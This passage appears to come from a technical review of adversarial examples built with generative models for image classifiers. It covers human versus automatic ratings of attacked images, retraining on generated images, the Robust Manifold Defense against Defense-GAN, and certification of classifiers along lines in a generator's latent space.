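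The ratings also give reason to doubt automatic measures of image quality. Jiang and colleagues had tested four of the same attacks with several such measures, including structural similarity, which compares an altered image with its original and equals 1 when they match. cAdv scored 0.98, NCF 0.83, SemAdv 0.79 and ACA 0.61. The raters' gaps put the attacks in nearly the reverse order, with ACA best and NCF worst. The results may differ partly because the two studies attacked different networks and the raters did not compare each image with its original. Even so, a high similarity score is poor evidence that people will find nothing odd. Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 automatic measures against their ratings and found none reliable.

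They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rate the images. It classified 96 per cent of the real photographs as real and flagged 89 to 95 per cent of the images from four of the attacks, but only 61 per cent of ACA's and 29 per cent of AdvPP's. It cost under $5 per attack, against about £215 for a full study, so it could serve as a first screen.

Fazlija and colleagues seem too harsh on the 2018 labels when they write that no earlier study with human raters, including that of Song and colleagues, offers statistically significant insights. The label share of 86.6 per cent for the network of Raghunathan and colleagues is based on 10,000 images, so its sampling error is below one percentage point. The screening and attention checks in SCOOTER are still an improvement, because they guard against careless raters, which a larger sample would not do.

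However, SCOOTER's raters judged only whether a photograph looked modified. They did not name what it showed, so the study did not test whether the label had stayed the same, which is the first condition in its definition. The 2018 crowd vote did test this. The omission matters most for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

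### Training on attacked images

Training a network on the generated images it misclassifies might correct those mistakes. Poursaeed and colleagues retrained their scene classifier on 400,000 clean photographs and 100,000 attacked ones.

| Test images | Original classifier (per cent correct) | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Altered noise | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| Altered styles | 0.0 | 76.9 |

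Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, whereas training on small pixel changes usually lowers it. Poursaeed and colleagues say this is because their attacked images are realistic, so learning to classify them doesn't conflict with the main task. Stutz and colleagues similarly view resisting such images as much the same as generalising well.

The improvement under attack is less convincing. The original classifier's scores of zero suggest that these test images were chosen because they fooled it. A new attack could search for images that fool the retrained classifier, but the paper reports no such test. Even a second classifier trained only on clean photographs might have done well on the images that fooled the first. On MNIST, an undefended network had correctly classified nearly all the digits that fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues.

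Generators can also supply training images that nobody has attacked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses them to learn variation that occurs naturally in the data, and contrasts this with the synthetic nuisances of earlier work. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses extra generated images for robustness to small pixel changes.

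### The Robust Manifold Defense

The attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) searches for pairs of generated images instead of single ones. It looks for latent codes z and z′ whose images, G(z) and G(z′), are close together but which the classifier labels very differently. Neither image needs to resemble a training image. The attacker also doesn't need to know either image's true label, because if two nearly identical images get different labels, at least one label is presumably wrong.

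Jalal and colleagues first used the idea to break Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest image its generator can make. They used the test digit as one image of the pair and searched for a generated image near it that the classifier misread. They added random noise to the generated image and averaged the loss over 100 samples, so that the attack would still work if Defense-GAN's own search found a slightly different input to the generator. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent, or 5 per cent with the settings recommended in the Defense-GAN paper. An earlier attack by Athalye and colleagues had reduced it to 55 per cent.

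As Jalal and colleagues write it, the limit allows an L2 change of up to 4.0, not far below the 4.5 that Mądry and colleagues thought could confuse a person. Jalal and colleagues took the limit from the earlier attack, so the comparison with 55 per cent is fair, but some of the altered digits may be hard to read.

Their defence trains the classifier to give the same answer to both images of each pair. The reasoning relies on distances. Suppose every real digit x lies within η of some generated image G(z), and an attacker moves x by at most ε to x′. G(z) is then at most η + ε from x′, so the generated image nearest to x′, G(z′), is no further away than that. Adding up the steps from G(z) to x, to x′ and to G(z′) gives

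‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε

A classifier therefore gives x and x′ the same answer if it gives both images in every generated pair within this distance the same answer, and if it gives each image the same answer as its generated counterpart.

The generator's quality matters a great deal here. If η = 1 and ε = 1.5, the pairs can be 5 apart, which may be enough to separate two different digits. Training would then teach the classifier to ignore a real change of digit, the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in certified networks. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator could make the classifier "overly defensive". They also found that training on too many pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's quirks and guess at random on real digits.

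They therefore used the pairs sparingly on MNIST. They started from a network trained with PGD under an L2 limit of 1.5, took one small training step on 50 pairs, returned to PGD training for five passes through the data, and repeated this cycle about ten times.

| MNIST accuracy under 100-step PGD | PGD training (per cent) | TRADES, another form of adversarial training | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
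| L2 change up to 1.5 | 89.87 | 91.82 | 96.25 |
| L2 change up to 2.5 | 75.90 | 68.86 | 95.16 |

When the limit rises from 1.5 to 2.5, accuracy falls by only 1.1 points for the network in the last column, compared with 14 and 23 points for the other two. The small drop could reflect real robustness, but it could also come from gradient masking, which had inflated the L2 results of Mądry and colleagues' network. Jalal and colleagues report only PGD here, so 96.25 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy that stronger attacks might lower.

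All these MNIST tests also start from real test digits, so they do not show whether the network resists generated ones. For faces, Jalal and colleagues did run a new attack after training. The share of valid pairs that changed the answer of a classifier that labels faces as male or female fell from 57 per cent before training to 22 per cent afterwards. This is better evidence than a test on old attack images, though the attack used the same kind of generator as the training.

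### Certificates over latent codes

A certificate can cover latent codes in place of pixel changes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, took two images, found their codes e₁ and e₂, and considered every code on the straight line between them:

e = e₁ + a · (e₂ − e₁), with a between 0 and 1

For two 3s with different slants, the images along this line might gradually change in slant. The aim is to prove what share of the line the classifier labels correctly.

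Convex enclosures such as Wong and Kolter's do badly at this because a convex set that contains two images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average. The average of two different 3s is a grey overlay of both, which the generator never produces and the classifier may well mislabel.

Mirman and colleagues follow the line itself through both networks. A ReLU network is linear except where a unit switches on or off, so a segment stays straight until it crosses such a point, where the method splits it in two. For example, if a unit's input rises from −1 to 3 along a segment, its output is 0 for the first quarter and then rises to 3, giving two pieces with weights of ¼ and ¾.

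The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the network's depth. To limit this, ApproxLine encloses groups of short, neighbouring pieces in boxes and applies interval arithmetic to them, as in IBP. The pieces certain to be classified correctly give a lower bound on the correct fraction of the line. If they make up 60 per cent of the line, boxes with an uncertain result make up 30 and certain errors make up 10, then between 60 and 90 per cent of the line is classified correctly. These bounds hold with certainty if the computation is exact, unlike an estimate from random samples.

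On MNIST, Mirman and colleagues tested 100 pairs of images with a generator that takes codes of 50 numbers. Two precise convex methods could not prove anything. The exact method, which follows every piece, worked but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. With larger networks for faces, the exact method often ran out of memory, while ApproxLine gave bounds less than 0.002 apart on average, in under 30 seconds. In one example, they added a moustache to a face by moving its code in a fixed direction. A classifier's output for 30 of its 40 features provably stayed the same along the whole path. Its output for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the path.

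*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that adjusts the generator so that different directions in its latent space change different features independently and continuously. Each kind of change then corresponds to a line segment of latent codes, which existing certification programs can handle.

These certificates cover larger changes than a small limit on pixel changes would allow, but only changes that the chosen generator can produce. A generator with 50 inputs can reach at most a 50-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and real digits generally lie slightly off it. A certificate along a line covers only one dimension of that surface, whereas Song and colleagues' search could change all of the generator's inputs at once. An attacker could also use a different generator to produce digits that the one used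 for certification cannot.

The generator also supplies the labels. If a path between two 3s passes through an image that people would read as an 8, a classifier that answers 3 along the whole path is scored as fully correct, even though it misreads that image. Mirman and colleagues point out that their method can test a classifier if one trusts the generator, or a generator if one trusts the classifier. If one trusts neither, the proof shows only how much the two agree.
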